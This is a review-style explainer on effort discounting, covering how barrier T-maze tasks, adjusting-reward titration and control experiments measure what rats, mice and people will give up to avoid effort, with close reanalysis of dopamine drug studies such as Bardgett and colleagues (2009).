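# Effort discounting: measuring how much cost an animal or an artificial agent will bear for a reward

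## What is effort discounting?

Effort discounting is the tendency to value a reward less as the effort needed to get it increases. Psychologists and neuroscientists measure it in rats, mice and people by offering a choice between a larger reward that takes work and a smaller one that takes little or none. Other researchers have since borrowed parts of the method to study artificial agents.

Bardgett, Depenbrock and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Modulates Effort-Based Decision-Making in Rats*, used a typical version of the choice. They placed a hungry rat at the foot of a T-shaped maze, with eight small food pellets at the end of one arm, behind a barrier 30 cm high, and two pellets at the end of the other, in the open. The rat had practised on lower barriers and could make the climb, so the test was whether it would climb for six more pellets.

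The food is the reward and the climb is the cost. The arm with eight pellets is the costly option, meaning the larger reward that requires effort or payment, and the arm with two is the cheap option, the smaller reward that requires little or none. (Abbreviations are a trap in this literature. Bardgett and colleagues write "LR" for the arm with the large reward, while another rat study, *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats*, puts the same two letters on the low-effort arm.)

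Subjective value is what an option is worth to a particular chooser, given both its reward and its cost. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices. The US National Institute of Mental Health includes the same idea in its classification of mental functions, where *Effort* covers the processes that compute a reward's value from its size and the "perceived costs" of physical or cognitive effort. The word "perceived" matters because a barrier of a given height may be easy for one rat to climb and hard for another.

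Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, describe rewarded behaviour as barter, in which an animal trades its labour for food. Other things being equal, animals and people tend to choose the option that demands less work, a tendency psychologists have called the principle of least effort since the 1940s. But Escobar and Mitchell (2025), in *A systematic review of effort discounting research in humans*, recall the psychologist Robert Eisenberger's point that hard work often brings larger rewards, so an animal may learn to find exertion itself somewhat rewarding. An experimenter therefore has to measure how much a climb deters an animal, and cannot infer it from the height of the barrier alone.

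### Why look for an indifference point?

Suppose two rats both climb a barrier for eight pellets on every trial and ignore two pellets in the open, so their preferences look identical. The experimenter then keeps the barrier the same but gradually reduces the number of pellets behind it. The first rat still climbs for five pellets but switches to the two in the open when only four remain. The second still climbs for four and switches at three.

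The indifference point is the combination of reward and cost at which the chooser takes the higher-cost and lower-cost options equally often. Mazur and Biondi (2009) defined it this way for pigeons and rats choosing between delayed rewards. Escobar and Mitchell also describe it as a switch point, where the chooser changes from one option to the other, and as a point of subjective equality. For the first of the two imaginary rats, it lies somewhere between four and five pellets. That many pellets behind the barrier are worth two in the open, so the climb reduces the reward's value to this rat by two to three pellets. For the second rat, the reduction is only one to two pellets.

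The method's main attraction is that an indifference point measures effort in units of the reward, whereas a preference only ranks two options. An indifference point can also show changes that a count of choices would miss. If a rat already takes the high-effort option on every trial, a drug that makes it more willing to climb cannot make it choose that option more often, but the rat can keep climbing for fewer pellets. Bardgett and colleagues claim only that an indifference point "may" be the more sensitive measure. Their caution seems right to me on logical grounds, since the gain should be largest for animals that choose the high-effort option on nearly every trial or almost never.

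### Raising the cost or lowering the reward

An experimenter can find an indifference point in two ways. One is to keep the rewards fixed and increase the effort. *Loss of NMDA receptors in dopamine neurons*, a study of mice, offered four chocolate pellets in one arm of a T-maze and one pellet in the other. After five sessions with both arms unobstructed, the experimenters placed a 5 cm obstacle in the four-pellet arm, then increased its height to 8, 12 and 14 cm, with five sessions at each height. Each such increase in the difficulty of the high-effort option is called a barrier step. The effort can also consist of lever presses. Salamone and colleagues describe a task from Stan Floresco's laboratory in which one press earned a rat two pellets, while four pellets required 2, 5, 10 or 20 presses.

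This method measures the indifference point in centimetres or presses. If a mouse climbed 12 cm for the four pellets but refused to climb 14 cm, its indifference point would lie between those heights, and a climb of about 13 cm would offset the value of the three extra pellets in that arm.

The other method is to keep the effort fixed and lower the reward. Bardgett and colleagues kept the barrier at 30 cm and removed one pellet each time the rat chose to climb, until it chose the two free pellets instead. This measures directly, in pellets, how much reward the rat needs to make the climb. Each removal is called a devaluation step. "Devaluing" a food also has an older, unrelated meaning in animal learning, which is feeding the animal beforehand so that it wants less of that food.

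Both methods pair one reward with one cost, but animals need time to get used to a new barrier height. When Bardgett and colleagues first put a 15 cm barrier in front of the eight pellets, their rats chose that arm less often, and by the third day they had partly returned to it. If an experimenter raises the barrier and tests immediately, the results will therefore reflect some unfamiliarity as well as effort. Rats don't need to learn a new skill when pellets are removed, so the experimenter can remove several in one day.

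Titration is a more refined way to find the point at which two options are equally attractive. After each choice, the experimenter adjusts a reward or a cost to make the option just chosen less attractive relative to the other. *Delay Discounting Measured Using an Adjusting Amount Procedure* (Lara and Mitchell, 2025) describes the rules for rats choosing between sugar water now and a larger amount later. The delayed reward stays at 150 microlitres and the immediate one starts at 75. If the rat takes the immediate reward, that reward shrinks by 10 per cent on the next trial. If the rat waits for the delayed one, the immediate reward grows by 10 per cent.

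A rat that values the delayed drink as much as 64 microlitres delivered at once accepts an immediate offer of 75 microlitres, then 67.5, and turns down 60.75. The offer rises to about 66.8, the rat accepts, the offer drops to about 60.1, and from then on it hovers around 64. The rat now chooses each side about half the time, so the percentage of choices is no longer informative, and the immediate amount on offer is used to measure the delayed drink's value. Lara and Mitchell take the median of that amount over the last 30 of 60 free choices. They also force the rat to sample the other side after it chooses the same side twice in a row, and they discard sessions in which 80 per cent or more of the later choices fell on one lever, because the offers had probably not settled.

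This version adjusts the smaller reward and keeps the larger one fixed, so it measures how much reward available without effort matches the larger reward that requires it. Bardgett and colleagues did the reverse. They shrank the larger reward to measure how much had to be behind the barrier to match a fixed amount with no barrier.

Titration can also measure effort discounting. Escobar and Mitchell describe a task in which people watch a stream of letters and judge whether each matches the one shown a set number of places earlier. Remembering further back is harder and pays more. People choose between an easy and a hard version, and the experimenter adjusts the money after each choice until the two are equally attractive. Repeating this at other levels of difficulty shows how the reward's value falls as effort rises.

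### Where the method came from

The barrier and the adjusting reward have separate histories. Salamone and colleagues (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, introduced the barrier T-maze as a "novel cost/benefit procedure". They wanted to know whether disrupting dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes an animal enjoy food less (anhedonia) or makes it less ready to exert itself (anergia). One arm of the maze held four pellets and the other held two, and for some rats a 44 cm barrier blocked the way to the four.

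Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, made rats choose the four pellets less often when they had to climb a barrier to reach them, but not when the path to both arms was clear. Depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, produced the same pattern. The rats evidently still preferred four pellets to two, which is evidence against a general loss of interest in food. But the experiment used only one barrier height and one pair of rewards, so it showed that the treatment changed the rats' preference but not how many pellets the climb was worth to them.

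The adjusting reward came from research on waiting. Richards, Mitchell and colleagues (1997), in *Determination of discount functions in rats with an adjusting-amount procedure*, let eight rats choose between a fixed amount of water after a delay and an immediate amount that changed with each rat's earlier choices. Green, Myerson and colleagues (2004), in *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats*, studied delayed food in both species. Bardgett and colleagues (2009), who included Green, cite both papers as precedents for their own procedure. They added Salamone's barrier and put the shrinking reward behind it.

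Research on people developed alongside the animal work. Escobar and Mitchell found 71 human studies that met their criteria, the earliest from 1999, and 89 per cent of them used money as the reward. The effort ranged from squeezing a handgrip to memory tasks. Participants experienced both the work and the reward on every trial, as a rat in the maze does, in only 7 per cent of the studies. In 62 per cent, the experimenter picked one choice at the end and made the participant carry it out, and in 31 per cent the work and the reward were both imaginary. The payment someone asks for an imagined climb may match what they would accept for a real one, but Escobar and Mitchell found only one study that compared hypothetical with potentially real outcomes for physical effort. It detected no reliable difference, and they ask for replications.

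### Effort is not delay

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it gets longer. Effort discounting is easy to confuse with it because researchers measure the two with very similar methods, and because more work usually takes more time. A rat that refuses to climb a barrier for food might dislike climbing, or it might dislike waiting.

Several findings distinguish effort discounting from delay discounting. Bardgett and colleagues cite earlier work in which damage to a rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reduced effortful choices. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect effortful choices but made rats favour rewards that came sooner. Escobar and Mitchell report that sleep deprivation in people steepened the discounting of mental effort but did not change delay discounting. Adolescents with attention-deficit/hyperactivity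 disorder discounted delayed rewards more steeply than their peers but did not discount physical effort more steeply.

Effort discounting and delay discounting are not completely separate. People who discount one kind of cost steeply also tend to discount the other steeply, though the correlation is weak to moderate. One statistical analysis in the review found separate factors behind the two, but when the researchers limited the analysis to two factors, effort and delay shared one. Escobar and Mitchell conclude that the processes are distinct. The brain and sleep results support this conclusion better than the correlations do, since noisy measurement can also produce a weak correlation. Even if the processes are distinct, the indifference point in an experiment may reflect waiting as well as effort unless the experimenter equalises the time that the two options take.

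### Why a break point is a different measure

An older test of motivation, the progressive-ratio task, increases the work required for each reward until the animal quits. Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025), in *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, trace the task to work by Hodos in 1961. In their standard version, a rat must press a lever once for the first pellet, twice for the second, three times for the third, and so on, so the first ten pellets require 55 presses. The break point is the highest requirement the animal completes before it stops.

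A break point measures how much work an animal will do for a reward. It does not show how much food the animal would give up to avoid that work, because the task offers no second reward of known size to compare with the first. Rivera and colleagues point out that the break point also reflects time, since larger requirements take longer to finish. Salamone and colleagues warn against treating it as a pure measure of how rewarding something is, because placing the lever higher reduces the break point even when the food stays the same.

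How much effort an animal will make for a reward also depends on what else it could be doing. Salamone and colleagues report that when eight rats working for preferred pellets also had ordinary laboratory chow within reach, their lever pressing dropped sharply. Rivera and colleagues gave rats a second lever that reset the requirement to a single press after a pause of 10 or 60 seconds. The rats worked longer before resetting when the pause was longer. An ordinary progressive-ratio task leaves the alternative unspecified, while a choice between a high-effort and a low-effort option fixes it in advance.

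## How does the barrier task find a rat's indifference point?

A rat can weigh a climb against food only if it knows what each arm holds and can get over the barrier. Bardgett and colleagues taught their rats both before removing any pellets, in stages that add up to 23 days.

### Training the rats

The experimenters used nine adult male Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain. They restricted the rats' food until the animals weighed 90 per cent of what they weighed when they could eat freely, so that they would work for a 20-milligram pellet. The maze had corridors 10 cm wide and arms 60 cm long. Each barrier was a wedge. The rat climbed its vertical face and walked down the slope behind it to the food. The experimenters got four barrier heights, 15, 20, 25 and 30 cm, by turning two wedges onto different sides.

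On the first day the rats explored the maze in groups of three and found food in both arms. For the next three days each rat went in alone, three times a day, with one pellet at the end of each arm. By the end of this stage every rat ate both pellets within a minute.

The rats then learned that one side was better. The experimenters always put the eight pellets on the right for six rats and on the left for the other three. For two days the rats could eat from both cups. For another two days a box blocked one arm on every trial, which forced each rat into each arm five times a day. In the last three days the rats chose freely, except that on the fifth and tenth trials the box closed whichever arm the rat had just chosen, to stop the rat from turning the same way every time. All nine eventually took the eight pellets on seven of their eight free choices.

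The experimenters first added the barrier at this stage, placing a 15 cm wedge about 10 cm inside the costly arm. On the first five trials, a rat stayed in the maze until it had climbed the wedge and eaten, or until five minutes had passed. After that, each trial ended once the rat had eaten from the arm it chose. The experimenters raised the barrier by 5 cm every three days until it reached 30 cm, then kept it at that height for the rest of the experiment.

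### Taking the pellets away

A discounting session had up to nine trials. On the first, the rat ate from both arms, which reminded it what each held. From the second trial on, it could eat only from the arm it entered first. Each choice of the barrier arm reduced that arm's eight pellets by one, and the first choice of the other arm ended that day's session.

The first imaginary rat described earlier, which would climb for five pellets but not for four, chooses to climb four times in such a session, for eight, seven, six and five pellets. Nine trials allow at most eight such choices, and the eighth would be for one pellet when two are free. A rat that prefers more food and less work should stop climbing before then.

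A rat may switch to the arm without the barrier for reasons that have little to do with the devaluation steps. It may be full after several helpings of pellets, or tired, or just trying the other side, as rats sometimes do. To check, Bardgett and colleagues compared three devaluation sessions with three in which the barrier arm held eight pellets throughout. The 30 cm barrier was in place in both conditions. They measured how long each rat went before first choosing the arm without the barrier.

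The rats switched sooner when the pellet reward was shrinking (paired t(8) = 3.3, p < .01). The average difference between the two conditions, taken rat by rat, was 3.3 times its standard error, and the 8 is the number of rats minus one. The rats also took longer per trial in the shrinking-reward condition, which might be hesitation over poorer offers.

So removing pellets does make rats switch earlier. But rats also sometimes chose the easier arm while the barrier arm still held eight pellets, and some of the switching in a discounting session probably has the same causes, whatever they are. Fullness should matter less in a discounting session, because the rat eats less. By a rough count, a rat that always climbs in a ten-trial session with constant rewards eats 68 pellets, while the rat in the example above eats 38. Bardgett and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, since a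 full rat's choices are a poor measure of whether eight pellets are worth a climb.

### From a count to a price

With the procedure working, the experimenters gave the same rats drugs that act on dopamine. Dopamine affects cells by binding to receptors on their surface, which come in five known types, D1 to D5. An antagonist blocks a receptor, and an agonist activates it. SCH-23390 blocks mainly D1 receptors, and haloperidol blocks mainly D2. In a separate study of each drug, every rat had one session on the drug and one on saline, a drug-free salt solution, so that each rat could be compared with itself.

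Bardgett and colleagues report the result as the number of trials until the rat chose the small reward. If that number included the trial with the small-reward choice, it would be at least one, but the mean under SCH-23390 was 0.5. They probably counted how many times a rat chose the large reward before first choosing the small one, which can be zero.

If a rat makes k costly choices, its last accepted offer was 9 − k pellets and its first refused offer was 8 − k. We subtract the two free pellets, as before, so the cost of the climb is between 6 − k and 7 − k pellets. The table applies this calculation to the published means. The first column of numbers comes from Bardgett and colleagues, and the other three were calculated for this report.

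| Treatment | Mean costly choices before the switch | Last accepted offer (pellets) | First refused offer (pellets) | Cost of the climb (pellets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, SCH-23390 study | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| SCH-23390 | 0.5 | off the scale for most rats | 8 for most rats | more than 6 for most rats |
| Saline, haloperidol study | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Haloperidol | 1.4 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 to 5.6 |

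Fractional values such as 5.2 pellets come from averaging over animals. The conversion also assumes that the first free choice of the day was for eight pellets, as the description of the procedure implies. The means are slightly imprecise too. Nine whole numbers can't average 0.5 or 5.5 to one decimal place (the nearest they can get is 0.4 or 0.6, and 5.4 or 5.6), so either the rounding was loose or a score is missing. None of this changes the overall result, but the decimals are only approximate.

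The 1994 experiment that introduced the barrier had already found that haloperidol makes rats choose the barrier arm less often, but the pellet count also measures the size of the change. For these rats, the climb offset about one pellet on saline and about five on haloperidol.

The result for SCH-23390 is harder to interpret because most of the rats seem to have refused even the first offer of eight pellets. A rat that does this has a count of zero, which shows only that avoiding the climb was worth more than six pellets to it, not how much more. A mean of 0.5 over nine rats amounts to four or five climbs in total, and the standard error of 0.4 suggests that only one or two rats made them all. The task found no indifference point for the rest. To find one, the experimenters would have needed a larger starting reward or a lower barrier.

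The two drugs can't be ranked from these numbers. The count fell by 4.1 under haloperidol and by 3.3 under SCH-23390, but the rats in the SCH-23390 study started from a lower count and most of them then dropped to zero, so the task could not have registered a fall much larger than 3.3.

The two saline rows come from the same nine rats facing the same barrier for the same pellets, yet the climb offset the value of about one pellet in the haloperidol study and nearly three in the SCH-23390 study, which began more than 40 days later. Bardgett and colleagues describe the saline results across their experiments as relatively consistent. That seems generous, since the difference of 1.7 pellets is about half the size of the drug effects. The difference doesn't undermine those effects, because each drug was compared with its own saline sessions (paired t(8) = 6.9 for SCH-23390 and 6.2 for haloperidol).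 But it does mean that the number of pellets needed to offset a 30 cm climb isn't fixed for a given rat, so comparing sessions held weeks apart is risky.

### Amphetamine and the D3 drugs

If blocking dopamine makes rats less willing to climb, releasing more dopamine should make them more willing. Bardgett and colleagues tested this with D-amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, giving it alone and after each of the two antagonists.

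The prediction held in the haloperidol study. Rats on amphetamine alone kept choosing the barrier arm for longer than rats on saline (p < .01), so they were climbing for fewer pellets. Amphetamine also partly offset the effect of haloperidol, as rats given both drugs chose the barrier arm more often than rats given haloperidol alone, but less often than rats given amphetamine alone. In the SCH-23390 study, amphetamine again countered the antagonist, but its effect on rats not given the antagonist was only a trend (p = .10).

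Neither the D3 receptor antagonist U99194 nor the D3 agonist 7-OH-DPAT, tested at two doses, changed the number of high-effort choices. With nine rats, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would have detected one close to the size of haloperidol's.

### Could the drugs simply have slowed the rats down?

Both antagonists made the rats much slower. The average time from being placed in the maze to first eating rose from 7.8 to 20.6 seconds under haloperidol, and from 5.8 to 83.6 seconds under SCH-23390. This was expected, because the experimenters had chosen doses that earlier work had shown to cut rats' movement by about half.

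Slowness could affect the rat's choice in two ways. If the drug makes climbing physically difficult, a refusal reflects the rat's ability more than how much it values the pellets. If the rat can still climb but takes much longer, the food comes late, and the experiment partly measures impatience.

Bardgett and colleagues argue that slowing can't be the whole explanation, mostly by citing cases where speed and choice didn't change together. The higher dose of 7-OH-DPAT slowed the rats from 6.8 to 12.3 seconds without changing their choices. Amphetamine on its own changed choices but not speed. They also cite an experiment by Denk and colleagues in which rats on twice as much haloperidol still chose the larger reward when both arms had a barrier. In the 1994 work, after damage to the dopamine supply of the nucleus accumbens, the rats' speed recovered sooner than their willingness to climb.

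This is a decent case for haloperidol. The comparison with 7-OH-DPAT is not exact, because 12 seconds is less than 21, but the two are in the same range. The case is weaker for SCH-23390, because nothing else in the experiment slowed the rats to anywhere near 84 seconds. Those rats also hardly ever climbed, so most of the choices behind that average were walks down an open corridor to two pellets. A dislike of barriers can't explain why a rat would take more than a minute to do that. However, Salamone and colleagues report that neither D1 nor D2 antagonists change which arm rats choose when there is no barrier, so a rat on such a drug can still tell a better arm from a worse one.

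The authors say their procedure can't rule out slowness or delay, and claim only that "some proportion" of the change in choice comes from the drugs' effect on effort. They tested only one dose of each antagonist, and suggest trying lower doses, which might change choices without changing speed. They also gave every rat the drugs in the same order, so earlier drugs could in principle have affected responses to later ones, although they left at least 48 hours between doses.

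### What the procedure can't measure

The experimenters reduced the number of pellets only behind a 30 cm barrier. The rats climbed lower barriers in training, with the full eight pellets behind them. The task therefore shows how many pellets each rat will give up to avoid a 30 cm climb, but not how that number changes with height. A rat that gives up three pellets to avoid a 30 cm climb might give up one and a half to avoid a 15 cm climb, or almost none.

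The measurement is also coarse. It shows how many pellets offset the climb for a single rat only to within one pellet, which is a lot when the number is between one and three. Averaging over nine rats makes the group estimate more precise, but not the individual ones. The sugar-water titration described earlier moved both up and down in steps of 10 per cent, so it could converge on a value. Here the offer only goes down, and the session stops at the first refusal. A rat that enters the barrier-free arm by mistake at seven pellets gets the same score as one that is no longer willing to climb, and such mistakes can only raise the estimate. In the drug studies each rat had just one session per treatment, so these errors were not averaged out over repeated sessions.

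An offer that only falls also causes a subtler problem. A 30 cm barrier stands between the rat and the food cup, so unless the rat can smell the difference, it doesn't know that a pellet has gone until it has climbed over, and it has to choose based on what it found last time. The rat in the example, which stopped after choosing the barrier arm four times, turned down four pellets, but it had last found five there. If it expected five again, its indifference point lies between five and six, and the climb offsets one more pellet than the simple conversion gives. (Bardgett and colleagues don't discuss this, and a rat might learn over many sessions that the pile always shrinks.) Running some sessions with a rising offer would expose the error, because the rat would then expect fewer pellets than the arm held.

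Habit can distort the count in the same way, and it seems to have done so in a recent experiment. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats*, from June 2026, used Bardgett's procedure on rats given doxorubicin, a cancer drug, and on untreated controls. The rats could climb a 30 cm barrier for four pieces of cereal or take one piece from an arm with no barrier. Each climb reduced the larger reward by one piece until both arms held one. The rats on doxorubicin climbed more times before switching arms than the controls did (t(21) = −2.579, p = .018).

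The arithmetic above implies that the treated rats had come to mind climbing less. That would be an odd effect of chemotherapy, and the experimenters don't believe it happened. They think the treated rats were perseverating, meaning they kept making a learned choice after the reason for it had gone, perhaps because poor working memory kept them from noticing how fast the reward was shrinking. In a separate lever task, the experimenters cut the larger reward for whole sessions at a time, and both groups adjusted about equally. That fits their explanation, since the rats had longer to notice the change.

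Another explanation is possible. The rats that later received doxorubicin had already run more on an exercise wheel before treatment, when food was freely available, so they may have been more energetic to begin with. When food was restricted, as it was for the maze, the groups ran about equally. Either way, a high count has at least two possible causes, an easy climb and a stubborn rat, and we can't tell them apart from the count alone.

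### Raising the barrier instead

Other laboratories keep the reward fixed and raise the barrier until the animal stops climbing it. *Loss of NMDA receptors in dopamine neurons* cites Bardgett's procedure as a model but does not shrink the reward. It compared seven ordinary mice with five mutants whose dopamine neurons lacked a receptor for glutamate, another chemical messenger. With no barrier in either arm, the ordinary mice chose four pellets over one on 85 per cent of trials and the mutants on 77 per cent. Both groups chose the four pellets less often as the barrier rose from 5 to 14 cm. The mutants tended to choose them less often than the ordinary mice, but the difference was not significant (p = .088).

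A series like this covers several levels of effort, which Bardgett's discounting sessions do not, but it can't measure how much extra reward would make up for each one. If a mouse stops climbing at 14 cm, we learn that three extra pellets are not enough at that height, but not whether five would have been. The percentages are also harder to interpret because the experimenters reran any trial in which a mouse entered the barrier arm but didn't cross the barrier. That rule discards arguably clear evidence that the mouse was unwilling to climb.

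Experimenters also need to choose the barrier heights carefully. Dieterich, Liu and Samuels (2021), in *Chronic non-discriminatory social defeat stress reduces effort-related motivated behaviors*, offered mice four pellets or two in a Y-shaped maze, with barriers of 10, 15 and 20 cm in front of the four. Half of the mice had spent ten days in repeated short encounters with an aggressive larger mouse. These stressed mice, both male and female, shifted towards the two-pellet arm. But at 15 and 20 cm many of the mice chose that arm almost every time, which left little room for a difference between the groups. As with SCH-23390 in the rats, once nearly every animal refuses to climb, the experiment can no longer show whether the climb takes slightly too much effort for the reward or far too much.

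Percentages are also easy to mistake for indifference points. In *Neurodevelopmental Disruption of Cortico-Striatal Function Caused by Degeneration of Habenula Neurons*, Lee and Goto (2011) damaged the habenula, a structure that helps to regulate dopamine, in week-old rats. At about a month old, the rats chose between three pieces of cereal and half a piece, with a barrier that rose from 0 to 5, 10 and then 20 cm over successive blocks of ten trials. At 10 cm, the healthy rats took the three pieces 95 per cent of the time and those with habenula damage 55 per cent.

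The damaged rats averaged 55 per cent, but most of them must have been near one extreme or the other, with some climbing almost every time and others hardly at all. The standard error was 12.2 percentage points over 12 rats, which gives a standard deviation of about 42 points between animals, close to the largest possible. If every rat had been indifferent and had chosen at random on ten trials, the standard deviation would have been about 16 points. The average is therefore poor evidence that a 10 cm climb cancelled out about two and a half pieces of cereal for a typical damaged rat. Bardgett's procedure finds each rat's switch point before anyone takes an average, so an experimenter can see how much the animals differ.

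## How do experimenters know that effort moved the choice?

A rat may stop climbing because the climb now seems too much work for the food, or because it is too weak to get over the barrier, has forgotten which arm holds more, has lost its appetite, can no longer tell four pellets from two, or dislikes the delay more than the effort. Neither a percentage of choices nor a switch point can distinguish these explanations, so experimenters run the choice again with one thing changed.

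### Removing the barrier

The simplest test is to remove the barrier and leave the food where it was. If a treatment has made a rat forget which arm holds the larger reward, or left it unable to tell the two rewards apart, the rat should choose badly even when both arms are open.

Salamone's 1994 experiments included this test, with separate groups of rats trained with and without the barrier. Haloperidol made rats less likely to choose the four pellets only when the barrier stood in the way. Depleting dopamine by injecting 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, had the same effect.

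For haloperidol, the analysis also confirmed that the size of the drug's effect depended on the barrier (a significant drug-by-barrier interaction). A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other would not have shown this, because two drops of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

Forgetting and confusion about the rewards therefore look unlikely. But a rat with a clear path to both arms never has to climb, so its choices can't show whether a treated rat can still climb.

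### Emptying the other arm

Cousins and colleagues (1996) tested that ability in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions alter relative response allocation in a T-maze cost/benefit task*. According to Salamone and colleagues, one version of the task had four pellets behind the barrier and nothing in the other arm. Rats with depleted dopamine still chose the four pellets, climbed the barrier and ate them. When the other arm held two pellets, the same kind of depletion made rats take those instead.

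So the depleted rats could climb, and they wanted food enough to do it. Weakness is harder to rule out completely. A weakened rat might manage the climb when there is no other food, but find it more tiring than before and avoid it when there is an alternative. Its choices would still reflect effort, because the same barrier would take more effort to climb. The test distinguishes a rat that can't climb from one that won't climb for two extra pellets, but it doesn't show why the second rat has become unwilling.

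### Putting a barrier in both arms

The best-known control adds an identical barrier in front of the smaller reward. The rat now has to climb whichever way it turns, so the arms differ only in reward, four pellets against two. If a treated rat that had been taking the two pellets when they had no barrier goes back to the four, it was able to climb, still wanted food, remembered where the larger reward was and preferred it. If it keeps going to the two pellets, effort can't be the whole reason.

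Walton, Bannerman and Rushworth (2002), in *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making*, used this control on rats with brain damage. Before surgery, all the rats climbed for the larger reward on almost every trial. The experimenters then destroyed the medial frontal cortex, which includes the cingulate cortex, by injecting a substance that overexcites neurons until they die. Afterwards the rats took the smaller reward on almost every trial. When the experimenters put a barrier in both arms, the same rats went back to choosing the larger reward.

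The reversal rules out a fixed preference for one side of the maze, because the rewards had not changed places. Walton and colleagues also went back to a single barrier and lowered it, or increased the difference between the two food rewards. Either change got the damaged rats climbing again. They needed a lower barrier or a larger difference in reward than healthy rats did, as expected if their indifference point had shifted. They had not become indifferent to food, or developed a fear of barriers that no reward could overcome.

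The same control gave a less clear result with haloperidol. In *Differential involvement of serotonin and dopamine systems in cost-benefit decisions about delay or effort*, Denk, Walton and colleagues (2005) gave 16 rats a choice between four pellets behind a 30 cm barrier and two pellets with no barrier. Each day, the rats made one forced trip into each arm of the maze, as a reminder, and then ten free choices. Drug testing started only once every rat was choosing the four pellets on at least 75 per cent of trials. Each rat then had one session on haloperidol and one on saline.

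Haloperidol made the rats choose the four pellets significantly less often when only one arm had a barrier. When both arms had a barrier, rats on haloperidol chose the four pellets on more than 80 per cent of trials. The drug's effect was significantly smaller with two barriers than with one (F(1,12) = 8.06, p < .05), so at least part of the effect depended on having an easier way to get food.

But even with two barriers, the rats chose the four pellets slightly less often on haloperidol than on saline, a difference that was also significant. An aversion to climbing can't explain this, because the rats had to climb in both arms. Denk and colleagues suggest that the drug may also have changed how much the rats valued the food, or may have affected their movement. The dose could matter too, because they gave twice as much haloperidol as Salamone had in 1994, when the drug did not affect choices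 in the open maze. Salamone and colleagues also describe a study of mice in which haloperidol did not affect choice when both arms had barriers.

Two of Denk's rats would not run after haloperidol, and a third had stopped running before the drug tests began, so the analysis covers 13 animals. The 80 per cent figure therefore leaves out the two rats that the drug affected most. Every rat also took the one-barrier test first, so some of the recovery could have come from more practice or from having had the drug before.

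### Does the rat still want the food?

A rat with a poor appetite might still prefer four pellets to two when both require the same climb, but not want the extra two enough to climb for them. Experimenters can check for this by reducing appetite on purpose and seeing what the rats choose.

Salamone and colleagues review many experiments in which rats could press a lever five times for a pellet they liked or eat ordinary chow from the floor of the box. Untreated rats got most of their food by pressing. Drugs that block dopamine receptors made them press less and eat much more chow. Rats fed beforehand pressed less but also ate less chow. Several appetite-suppressing drugs also reduced pressing, but none increased how much chow the rats ate. The dopamine results therefore don't fit a general loss of appetite, because those rats kept eating but switched to the food that took less work.

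Another experiment in the review used sugar water for both options, so the rewards differed only in strength. Rats could press seven times for a strong solution or drink a weaker one without pressing. Tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine, made them choose the weaker solution more often. The same doses did not change which solution they preferred when neither required work, and did not dull their reactions to a pleasant taste.

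Fullness is a related problem in any session that continues until the animal stops working. Porter and Hillman (2019) checked for it in *A Novel Weight Lifting Task for Investigating Effort and Persistence in Rats*, in which rats pulled a rope attached to a weight to get sugar water. At the end of the session, the experimenters removed the rope, waited two minutes and then offered two free drinks. They recorded a rat as full if it left both, partly full if it drank one, and not full if it drank both. A rat that stops pulling but finishes both free drinks probably didn't stop because it was full. However, the check can't detect a rat that is still hungry enough to drink free sugar water but no longer hungry enough to work for it.

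### Is the cost effort or time?

Waiting is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because effort takes time. Denk and colleagues filmed their rats in the maze with two barriers and timed three stretches of each run: from the start to the junction, from the junction to the top of the barrier, and from the top down to the food. Haloperidol slowed the rats mostly in the first and last stretches, and only slightly during the climb. They conclude that the climb took too little time to explain the rats' choices.

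The timings alone don't show that effort moved the choice, because a slow descent from the barrier also delays the food, and haloperidol makes rats less willing to wait. Denk and colleagues showed this reduced willingness to wait in a second task with no barriers, where rats could have two pellets at once or ten pellets after 15 seconds behind a closed door. On haloperidol they chose the ten pellets less often. When both rewards came after 15 seconds, they again chose the larger one on more than 80 per cent of trials.

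The same experimenters got more informative results from pCPA, a drug that affected patience but not climbing. They gave half the rats pCPA, which stops the body from making serotonin, another chemical messenger. In a separate group of rats, the same treatment lowered serotonin by 85 to 95 per cent in the three brain regions they measured. Rats on pCPA chose the delayed ten pellets less often than untreated rats, but they climbed the 30 cm barrier just as often. If rats avoided barriers mainly because of the wait, losing serotonin should have made them avoid the barrier more. The climb took much less than 15 seconds, so a small loss of patience might not have shown up in the barrier task. But if the wait was too short to matter to an impatient rat, it was probably not why rats avoided the barrier.

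Time is a bigger problem in lever-press effort discounting. In the task from Floresco's laboratory, a rat can press once for two pellets or up to 20 times for four, so a rat that prefers the single press may be avoiding the extra work or the extra delay.

To separate effort from waiting, experimenters can delay the reward for the easier option. Suppose a rat can press once for two pellets or 20 times for four, and 20 presses usually take it eight seconds. The experimenter delivers the two pellets eight seconds after the single press, so both rewards involve the same wait but only one takes 20 presses. If a drug still moves the rat towards the single press, a general dislike of waiting can't be the reason. Salamone and colleagues report that in a study by Floresco's group, flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, made rats choose the four pellets less often, independently of any effect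 of delay.

To keep the waits equal when a drug slows pressing, the experimenter has to base the delay on the rat's speed under the drug. A delay based on the rat's normal speed will be too short, and the reward for the high-effort option will again come later.

Experimenters can also make each action harder instead of requiring more actions. Porter and Hillman designed their rope task partly for this reason, because they thought requiring more lever presses increased both effort and time. The rat always pulls the rope 30 cm, and the experimenters add lead weights in steps of 45 g, up to 225 g. Heavy pulls may still take longer than light ones.

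These two ways of raising effort may not be interchangeable. Denk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment suggesting that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens matters for how many times a rat will press a lever, but not for how hard it will press. They take this to mean that dopamine supports sustained effort more than forceful effort. We would also expect this result if some of the apparent sensitivity to effort in lever tasks were really sensitivity to time.

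### When cost and benefit change together

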